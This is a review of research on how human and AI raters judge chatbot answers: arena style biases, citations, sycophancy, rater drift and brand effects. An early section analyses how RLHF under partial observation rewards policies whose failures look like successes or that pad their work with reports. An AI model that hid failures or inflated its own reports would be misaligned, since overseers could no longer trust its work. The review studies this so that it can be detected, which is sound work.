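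That second study is only weak evidence against the finding that an assertive tone hides errors. Tone made little difference to participants' views, but they tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. In the 2023 experiment, raters did notice the difference between assertive and cautious texts.

None of these newer studies compares human verdicts on the same model before and after RLHF, or covers code or long research reports. The code figures above come from a model with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the ones programmers now use. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find.

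### Why training can reward the appearance of success

Lang and colleagues analyze mathematically what happens when an AI is trained to maximize the scores of the rater described earlier, who sees only part of what the AI did.

Each run of the AI has a true value, which is what the rater would give it after seeing everything, and an apparent value, which is what the rater gives it after seeing only a part. The difference can go either way:

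overestimation error = apparent value − true value, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = true value − apparent value, or 0 if that is negative

In this field, a policy is a way of behaving that a model has learned. Researchers can compare two policies by averaging these errors over many runs. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher, meaning that raters overrate it more and also rate it higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower, meaning that raters underrate it less but its work is worse. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

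Suppose a successful run is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Policy 1 succeeds 70% of the time, and its failures are visible. Policy 2 succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures look like successes. A rater who trusts appearances gives policy 1 an average score of 0.7, which is correct, and policy 2 an average of 1.0. Policy 2's true average is 0.6, so its average overestimation error is 0.4, while policy 1 has none. Policy 2 shows deceptive inflation relative to policy 1, and training on these scores would favor policy 2.

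The effect on individual votes is smaller. If the rater compares one run from each policy and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, policy 2 wins about 57% of the time, compared with about 48% if the rater saw everything. But training optimizes the scores underlying the votes, and a small majority for the worse policy is enough to push training toward it.

Overjustification can arise when a rater doubts successes they can't see. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and leaves no message when it does. The rater thinks a run without a message is as likely to be a skipped task as a success, and gives it 0.5. The agent's failures are visible and score 0, so its average rating is 0.35, half its true average of 0.7. If the agent adds a long report to each success, the rater no longer has any doubt, but the burden of reading the report lowers the value of each success from 1 to 0.8.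 The true average falls from 0.7 to 0.56, while the rater's average rises from 0.35 to 0.56. Training would favor the reports even though the user is worse off with them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was good, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

At least one of these two problems provably appears whenever the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best to them. For any policy, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or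 both. More overestimation, together with the higher apparent value, is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation, together with the lower true value, is overjustification.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that training has enough comparisons to learn the rater's scores exactly. It also assumes an idealized rater, and Lang and colleagues expect real people to do no better. The theorem does not estimate how large the problem will be. If the hidden part of the work rarely matters, the policy that looks best to the rater may be nearly as good as the best one.

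The disputed reading experiment is close to an extreme case of this theory, because its reward model was given the arguments and none of the passages. It doesn't fit exactly, because the theory assumes that the AI sees everything, and the language model in that experiment was also missing most of the passage.

### What if the rater knows how the view is limited?

In the case of the two policies, the rater might learn that some failures look like successes. How much this helps depends on what else the rater knows.

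If half of the runs come from each policy and the rater cannot tell which is which, a run that looks successful really is a success about 76% of the time. The rater can give every such run 0.76, which is the best available estimate. Policy 2 still comes out ahead, because all of its runs look successful and only 70% of policy 1's do. The rater needs to know how often each policy's apparent successes are real:

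| What the rater knows | Average score for policy 1 | Average score for policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every run at face value | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Knows how often apparent successes are real overall | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Knows how often they are real for each policy | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Only the last rater ranks the policies correctly. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how each policy behaves will rank them correctly, but they call this case unrealistic. Such a rater could give the right average score without looking at any runs.

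A developer could instead keep the same raters and correct for their limited view during training. Suppose the developer knows that the earlier rater, who valued a clean log at 0.8, expects a clean log to mean success four times out of five. That score fits a success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth 0, but it also fits a success worth 0.75 and a hidden failure worth 1, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 is also 0.8. The developer can't tell which pair of values is right from more ratings of clean logs, and a model trained on the second pair would learn to prefer hidden failures. If successes are visible in other runs, the developer can use ratings of those runs to find the value of a success, and then calculate the value of a hidden failure.

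Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four simple simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, although in one of those the ratings did not determine the answer and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, whereas a developer would have to estimate what real raters assume about the parts they cannot see, and those assumptions differ from person to person. Small errors in that estimate do limited damage if the ratings are enough to determine the values. If the ratings are not enough, even a perfect estimate can lead training to the wrong policy.

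## Which features of the text itself win votes?

Voters who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still see its length, layout and citations. Researchers have used arena votes to estimate how strongly each feature correlates with winning. Because the models stay anonymous until after the vote, a developer's reputation should have little effect on the results.

### How style control works

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research organization that then ran Chatbot Arena described a way to separate a model's style from the rest of its performance. The method, called style control, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and adds four visible differences between the two answers:

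P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄)))

Here a and b are still the models' scores. Each d is how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, list items, bold text or headers), and each c is a coefficient for how strongly that feature goes with winning. The calculation has four steps.

1. For every vote, count the tokens, list items, bold phrases and headers in each answer.
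2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two counts by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
3. Divide each result by its standard deviation across all votes, so that the four features share a common unit.
4. Find the set of scores and coefficients that makes the recorded votes most probable.

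The scores now predict which model would win if the two answers did not differ in these features. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one by 60 votes to 40, a score gap of 0.41. If its answers are usually one unit longer and the coefficient for length is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the gap. With the remaining 0.16, the wordy model would be predicted to win only 54% of votes when the answers are equally long.

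A coefficient is easier to read as a change in the odds, the number of wins for each loss. With a coefficient of 0.29, each unit multiplies the odds by e^0.29, or about 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. One unit is one standard deviation of the proportional difference from step 2. If that standard deviation were 0.3 for length, an answer of 650 tokens would be one unit longer than an answer of 350. The formula is crude for lists, because one list item against none counts as much as twenty against none.

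In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher figure included some of the effect of length. Adjusting the rankings for length and formatting moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th place to 10th and Grok-2 mini down from 6th to 18th.

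### Length and formatting in two newer arenas

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and used NVIDIA's own chatbot from that base as a reference. Visitors online and at a conference compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. It won 57% of the votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

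The 72% figure does not isolate the effect of length, because some of the models that wrote short answers may also have been worse. The lowest-rated model gave answers under 150 characters about a fifth of the time. Style control partly corrects for this by giving each model its own score. The table compares the resulting coefficients with those from 2024, with 95% intervals in brackets where Huang and colleagues give them.

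| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |

In the first round, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. But the estimates came from only 795 votes on eleven models, and the order changed in the second round, when the coefficient for bold text vanished and the one for length more than doubled. The combined effect was steadier. Being one unit ahead on length, lists and bold text together roughly doubled an answer's odds of winning in the first round and multiplied them by 1.84 in the second. So it is much clearer that voters preferred long, formatted answers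 than which of these features mattered.

By the usual standards, these voters were paying attention. Huang and colleagues dropped votes that came too fast for the person to have read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. But an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a false statement.

Between the rounds, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to train it. The agent with the lowest-rated model raised the model's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating rose sharply even after style control. Models could also do well without longer answers. Another model improved while its answers stayed about the same length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed near the top with much shorter answers.

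A far larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. It measured the raw difference in each feature between the two answers rather than the proportional difference, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table.

When bold text was considered alone, responses with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% after controlling for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% after also controlling for length and several measures of language. An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. With all these features included, one standard deviation more length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and the same increase in headers with 6.8% higher odds. Lists no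 longer had a clear association with winning.

Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, had the largest positive association with winning votes in the full model, at 16.8%. Voters can't see this at a glance as they can bold text, so they were probably responding to more than layout. They might not have liked the vocabulary itself, since an answer that uses the specific terms of its subject also scores well on this measure.

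Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, its association with votes was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several, while the association for vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of what an AI can do, or those who choose to continue may have different questions or habits.

### Are the adjusted rankings more accurate?

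Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In Compar:IA's public ranking on 27 July 2026, turning on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, which only shows that it fits what they already thought. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with tests of capability that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking.

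The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw one with all seven tests that had enough models in common with the arena. None of the differences was statistically clear, and some tests shared only ten models with the arena. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, so the comparison does not cover the most striking moves. Still, if formatting were unrelated to capability, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the tests, and there is no sign that it did. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

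### Do citations win votes when they don't support the claim?

A citation lets voters check a claim, but it can also impress voters who never open it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often, with odds about 23% higher per unit (coefficient 0.209).

To test whether the content of citations affected votes, the researchers used a language model to compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages cited for them. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

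This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that an irrelevant link wins votes by itself. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the extra claims. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also near misses, where the source covered a related subject or the answer went slightly beyond what the source said.

Researchers voting on scientific questions behaved differently. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, compared answers based on the scientific literature. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so bad citations hurt an answer about as much as good ones helped it. The number of citations hardly mattered, at 0.039. These voters could draw on their knowledge of the field and had an hour's training, so they may have recognized a misused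 paper without opening it.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. When they held length, content and variety of sources constant, one standard deviation more citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning. With variety fixed, extra citations largely meant citing the same sources again. Greater variety of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance. The researchers who voted appear to have liked answers that drew on many papers and disliked ones that kept repeating their references.

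Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA, in which people who had doctorates or were working towards them judged scientific answers. An answer's chance of winning also fell by 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between its numbered citations and its reference list. A rater can spot a missing reference by reading the answer, but has to know the cited paper or look it up to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Raters in both datasets could look at the sources, but the votes don't show how many did.

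### Tone and agreement with the user

Arena later extended style control to emoji and tone. *Sentiment Control* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

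Other collections of ratings show weaker or different preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with two other datasets and found that raters in those datasets preferred polite answers, while arena voters apparently did not. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were slightly more positive than those they rejected, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and sentiment, politeness and length each had limited influence. The preference for enthusiasm may therefore be partly specific to arena voters.

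These figures also can't show whether confidence wins votes, because a confident tone need not be warm. Arena's "neutral" category covers calm, factual writing, which can be very confident. The better evidence on confidence is still the 2023 experiment in which raters missed more errors in assertive texts, though it didn't measure votes.

Agreement with the user is harder to study from votes, because an answer may agree simply because the user is right. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues avoided this problem by making pairs of answers that differed in one chosen feature. In some pairs, that feature was sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. Language models acting as judges favoured the sycophantic version more strongly than people did. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges to save money could therefore end up with a more sycophantic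 chatbot.

### Did voters become harder to please?

The coefficients above describe voters at particular times, and voters' standards can change. On Arena, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month for pairs of models whose versions never changed, which looks like a change in standards. Chen and colleagues, who published this result in November 2026, had to show that the models had not become worse.

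They first excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing product. The remaining models were either dated versions, which developers publish as fixed, or models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) were public in a single version. Fourteen pairs of these models had plenty of votes from each year. "Both are bad" votes became more common for all fourteen, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

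A company can change how a fixed model behaves by changing its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at models whose answers had kept a stable length. The share still rose by 1.16 points a month. To check whether people had begun to ask harder questions, they adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the request, and found a rise of 1.57 points a month. On easy English questions alone, the rise was 1.30 points. The share also kept rising between changes to the website's design.

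Voters became harsher over time. Among voter codes that appeared over at least a month, votes under the same code became harsher by 1.90 points a month. New voters' first recorded votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Having just seen a strong model made no difference to the next verdict, which suggests that standards rose gradually as people got used to better AI. Voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), even though a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

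Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters had raised their standards for an acceptable answer or begun to notice more flaws. If closer reading were the main cause, one might expect voters to have become better at picking the stronger model, but in 2024 they did not. This is weak evidence that their standards rose. Either way, the same mark means something different in 2023 and 2024, even if an answer's length and layout appealed to voters equally in both years.

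### Is a preference for longer answers a bias?

A longer answer may win because it says more, in which case style control would remove some of the credit for quality along with the effect of style. LMSYS raised this objection to its own method, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation that voters want a complete answer and stop caring about length once they have it. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was less than half as large for simple factual questions as for all questions. However, a simple preference for longer text could also weaken as answers get longer.

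Hou and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by estimating how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. In the SciArena votes, an answer with more unique content was more likely to win, by 4.2 points per standard deviation, and length had no clear effect once they accounted for this. In ResearchQA they found the opposite, with a 21.4-point effect for length and none for unique content. The SciArena result deserves more weight because the ResearchQA dataset is tiny and compares only two models. But the SciArena votes come from experts, and general arena voters may be easier to impress with length.

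More votes of the same kind won't settle whether style itself wins votes, because length and layout vary from model to model along with everything else in the text. An experiment could instead show voters the same answer in one of two styles, assigned at random. Formatting is easy to test this way, since a researcher can remove the bolding without changing any words. Zilinskas and colleagues propose such an experiment for arenas, along with records of how long people look at each answer and how far they scroll. They predict that formatting will matter more in single exchanges than in longer conversations.

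Length is harder to vary without changing the content. A study could compare the original answer with a version padded with repetition and an equally long version that adds correct, relevant information. If the padded version beat the original, voters would be rewarding length itself. If only the informative version did, they would be rewarding the added information, and the objection would be right.

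Even if bold text did win votes, voters could be right to prefer it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies which found that, on average, headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. To test whether formatting misleads raters, researchers would need to add it to both correct and incorrect answers. Raters should reject more of the incorrect answers if the formatting makes them easier to check, but approve more of them if it only makes the answers look impressive.

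Few experiments manipulate the answers, and those that do give only partial evidence of which features win votes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the flaws. But very short answers also leave things out, so their low ratings could be due to length, missing content or both.

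Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs that come closer to the two-styles design. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and produced answers that differed in the chosen feature. They mainly compared people with reward models. The two were closest on structured formatting, where their preference rates differed by about 15%. The difference was more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, both of which the reward models favored more than people did. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a mild human preference or favor a feature that people do not much like.

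## Does the name of the model or its developer change the rating?

Arena hides the names of its models until people have voted. Elsewhere, raters often know whose output they are judging. Someone who gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up knows it came from ChatGPT, and a company comparing two suppliers' models normally knows which is which. If the name affects these ratings, they partly measure reputation.

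A clean test would need human raters, the same output under every name, and the names of real developers, assigned at random. Researchers could show each rater two different answers side by side, randomly labelling one as OpenAI's and the other as Google's. Showing a rater the same answer under both names would reveal what was being tested. If names don't matter, raters should choose the answer labelled as OpenAI's about 50% of the time, even if one answer is much better than the other. For example, if the better answer gets 70% of the votes under either name, the OpenAI label gets 70% when it is on that answer and 30% when it is on the other, which averages 50%.

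The experiment could be quite small if the text is hard to judge. In the earlier illustration, the more respected name won 69% of the votes on such text, and researchers would need about 50 votes from different people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would need about 800 to have the same chance of detecting the effect on easy-to-judge text, where the name won 55% of the votes.

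No published experiment seems to have tested whether rival developers' names change people's ratings. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI judges react to model names, but assumed without testing that names would not affect people. Other studies of AI judges also provide no evidence about people, and their results conflict. Swapping names shifted the judges' scores in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), while showing true names barely changed the judges' preference for their own output in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

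### The nearest tests

Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009) ran this kind of test on search engines in *Brand and its Effect on User Perception of Search Engine Performance*. They took Google's results pages for four searches, removed everything that identified Google, and added the logo and search box of Google, Yahoo!, MSN or an in-house search engine with no public reputation. The links and their layout were the same under all four brands. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 25, did one search task with each brand and rated the links as relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant.

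*Brand awareness and the evaluation of search results* (Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, 2007), an early report of the experiment, gives a 25% difference in average relevance rating between the highest-rated brand and the lowest. Participants also clicked on more links under the Yahoo! logo than under MSN's, but this does not necessarily mean they preferred the results, because someone who finds a good page at once may click only once. Familiarity does not explain the pattern well, because 31 participants said they often used Google and only 10 mentioned Yahoo!.

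The effect of the brand on clicks also varied with the search. Google's logo drew the most clicks for a search about housing, and Yahoo!'s drew the most for music and travel. But only eight people saw each combination of brand and search, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a brand can change ratings of identical output than it is of which brands raise them.

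The closest test of a real chatbot's name is *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026). It showed 1,502 American adults advice on matters such as lowering cholesterol and chest pain, attributed at random to ChatGPT, an invented "AI nurse" or a human nurse. On those two subjects, the advice averaged 3.21 out of 5 for credibility when attributed to ChatGPT and 3.13 when attributed to the AI nurse. This gap could easily be chance, and the margins of error suggest that the true gap is no more than about 0.2 points. The content of the advice mattered more, since advice that fitted common sense scored 0.34 points higher than accurate advice that went against it.

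This is some evidence that people don't much mind which AI is named as the source, but the researchers also described the AI nurse as trained on medical data and ChatGPT as not built for clinical use. ChatGPT's fame may have raised its ratings about as much as the claim of special training raised the AI nurse's. Each participant also saw only one source, so nobody had to choose between them. The averages may also hide differences between people. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent, but their scepticism had no clear connection with their ratings of ChatGPT.

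Some other evidence can't isolate the effect of a name. If a class of two dozen students rates several models with the names showing, differences in the ratings could come from the answers or the names. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, an informal website let people choose between its answers and GPT-4o's without knowing which was which, but the voters had chosen to take part, and no comparison group saw the names. Polls on whether people trust American or Chinese AI measure attitudes to a country, which may or may not affect how someone rates a particular answer.

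### The same model, sold as better or worse

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied how they described a model to the people using it. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4).

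An introductory page described the model that participants were supposedly about to use. It gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, rated its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, and compared it with others in its family. A third of the participants read a description of the model they were really using. Another third read about a stronger model from the same developer, and the rest read about a weaker one.

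Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, drafted a message to an employer, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the tasks on two questionnaires. These were the average ratings before use:

| Introductory page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
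| Oversold the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Described it correctly | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold the model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group's ratings of perceived intelligence were 0.66 standard deviations higher than the undersold group's. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the oversold group would give the higher rating about 68% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the low ratings in the undersold group. The gap was smaller for usefulness and ease of use, at 0.43 standard deviations.

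According to the paper's description of the procedure, the first questionnaires came before the introductory page. If so, the page could not have influenced the answers, but the analysis treats them as a reaction to it. The description is probably wrong, because random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence by chance (p = 0.0009).

After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, so the gap was narrower but had not closed. The further the page had been from the truth, the more people's ratings moved. The page affected people who used chatbots often about as much as people who rarely did.

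The remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because the undersold group had better models. The strongest model in a family can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. If people had judged only by what the model did, the undersold group should have had the higher opinion.

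### Did the description affect the work?

Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the finished work. Better models led to better work (coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), while the description made no clear difference (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.28).

The description did seem to change how people worked, at least on the letter task. The oversold group sent more messages, and shorter ones, as if they kept asking for another try. The undersold group wrote longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas. The oversold group's submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17. This task was the most open-ended of the three, but it always came last, so the difference may have grown over time rather than because the task was open-ended.

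In tests that use live conversations, the name may lead people to write different requests and so get different answers. Their ratings then reflect both the name and the answers. The search-engine experiment avoided this problem by setting the results in advance.

Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how far their ratings moved (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two questionnaires), and so did how much more confident they felt about working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the finished work did not predict this (−0.01 and 0.11). Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure how well someone managed their expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

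That goes further than the data support. GPT-5's marks agreed only loosely with those of human graders (a correlation of about 0.30), although the human graders agreed with one another no better. For work done with the GPT models, the correlation was 0.18, which could be due to chance. Participants may have responded to qualities that these marks did not measure. People who said a model had exceeded their expectations then rated it higher than before, but this is also unsurprising, since the two answers express nearly the same opinion. The researchers reply that participants gave the two answers at different times and on different scales.

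The experiment also does not show how a developer's name affects ratings. A participant using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, but never that it was Claude, which another developer makes. The marks for reasoning and creativity might have had the same effect without a name. The researchers also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. They note that the main results appear on both questionnaires, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people filled in both.

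Morabito and colleagues apply their warning to public rankings such as Arena's, but it is more relevant to thumbs-up buttons, satisfaction surveys and trials inside companies, where people can see the model's name. Arena's votes are blind, so voters' general expectations of AI apply to both answers. The warning could still apply to blind rankings if voters can recognize a model by its style, a possibility the researchers raise but did not test.

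### Choosing the weaker model, and getting help from no model

People may also have a low opinion of a model because they knew it was the weaker option when they chose it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two models with the same invented name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model, but 39.3% did when they also saw that it had a much better energy rating.

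Among the 173 people who saw the energy ratings, those who had chosen the three-star model were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. Their median quality rating was 5.00, against 5.33 for the five-star model, which was supposedly stronger. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the five-star model would give the higher quality rating about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The two groups wrote about the same number of messages, of about the same length.

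Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but the participants chose their own groups, and people who care enough about energy to give up two stars may also be stricter judges. To rule that out, the researchers could have let people choose and then told a random half that their choice was unavailable and they would get the other model.

Earlier experiments tested for placebo effects without using any AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people who believed this expected to do better, and they still held this belief after finishing the puzzles.

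In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), even people who had been led to expect a poor AI responded faster and did better when they thought it was assisting them. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, a poor description lowered people's opinions but did not change the quality of the work. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. In the placebo study, people did the whole task themselves, so feeling supported could affect the result directly, whereas Morabito and colleagues' participants had a real model doing much of the work. The placebo studies also compared supposed AI help with no help, so they are weak evidence on whether people would rate one developer's model above another's.

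### Does it matter which country the model comes from?

Researchers have tested the effect of a developer's country more directly than the effect of its name. In an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated with a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers introduced the chatbot as a new, state-of-the-art model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. Every participant actually debated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's opinion.

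Before the debate, labeling the model as Chinese reduced participants' "human-like trust" in it, meaning that they were less inclined to think it honest and concerned for its users (d = 0.26). They trusted its competence just as much.

That doubt did not make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive. On a 100-point scale, participants moved on average from 25.4 to 35.8 towards the position it defended, with no clear difference between the labels. Those who thought they were debating a Chinese model did not argue back more or concede less. People with a defensive pride in their country changed their minds less than others under both labels.

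Someone may reject a conclusion and still think the argument was good, so persuasion is not the same as a rating. The closest measure to a rating of the output came from a questionnaire after the debate, in which participants rated how objective the chatbot had been. Their ratings were about the same under both labels, although the result does not quite exclude a small difference. For persuasion, the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.28 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed a smaller one.

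Both company names were invented, so participants knew only the country and a short, flattering description. Some people already know an established Chinese brand such as DeepSeek from news coverage or from using its models. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a real Chinese developer, or whether Americans prefer OpenAI to Anthropic.

The country did matter in a smaller experiment in Singapore. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, asked 139 people to rate the credibility of social media posts about health. Participants then saw one of the false posts again, with a warning that either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model" had marked it as fake. Average belief in the post fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a 5-point scale. The country named in the warning changed the result by about 0.3 points, roughly a ninth of the fall.

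Chua and Han's participants saw a verdict without reasons, so they had little to judge it by except the label. Liu and colleagues' participants had three rounds of argument to consider. This fits the idea that a name affects ratings more when the text gives readers less to assess. But the two experiments also differed in country, subject and outcome. Chua and Han also recruited partly by asking people to pass on the invitation, so their sample may not represent Singapore.

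### When people have a reason to distrust the name

What people associate with a name can also change while the product stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. All of them discussed that view with ChatGPT, knowing it was ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed it to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

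Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added information about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Other participants read that AI has biases which developers try to correct, with no mention of a party, and the rest read nothing.

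Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%, so the photograph and the details about Altman may have added little. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken view completely, compared with 22.1% with the stronger warning.

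People who read the stronger warning stayed engaged with the chatbot, writing more and arguing more. They also rated it as less persuasive, and it had in fact persuaded them less. In Chaiken's terms, the warning seems to have made people read more closely but less sympathetically, rather than giving them a shortcut that saved effort.

A warning weakened persuasion when a Chinese label did not, possibly because the warning told people what was wrong with the source, in terms of a rivalry they cared about, while the label left them to work out why a Chinese company's views on social media might be suspect. But the results may conflict less than they seem to. The stronger warning made a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.28 or more, so their much smaller experiment might have missed a label effect as large as the warning's.

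A developer's name has no fixed effect on ratings. A test using OpenAI's name might give one result this year and another after a scandal or a successful launch. The test would also need to record what raters already believed about each company, because a name that raises some people's ratings and lowers others' could show no effect on average.

### The same paper under a famous name

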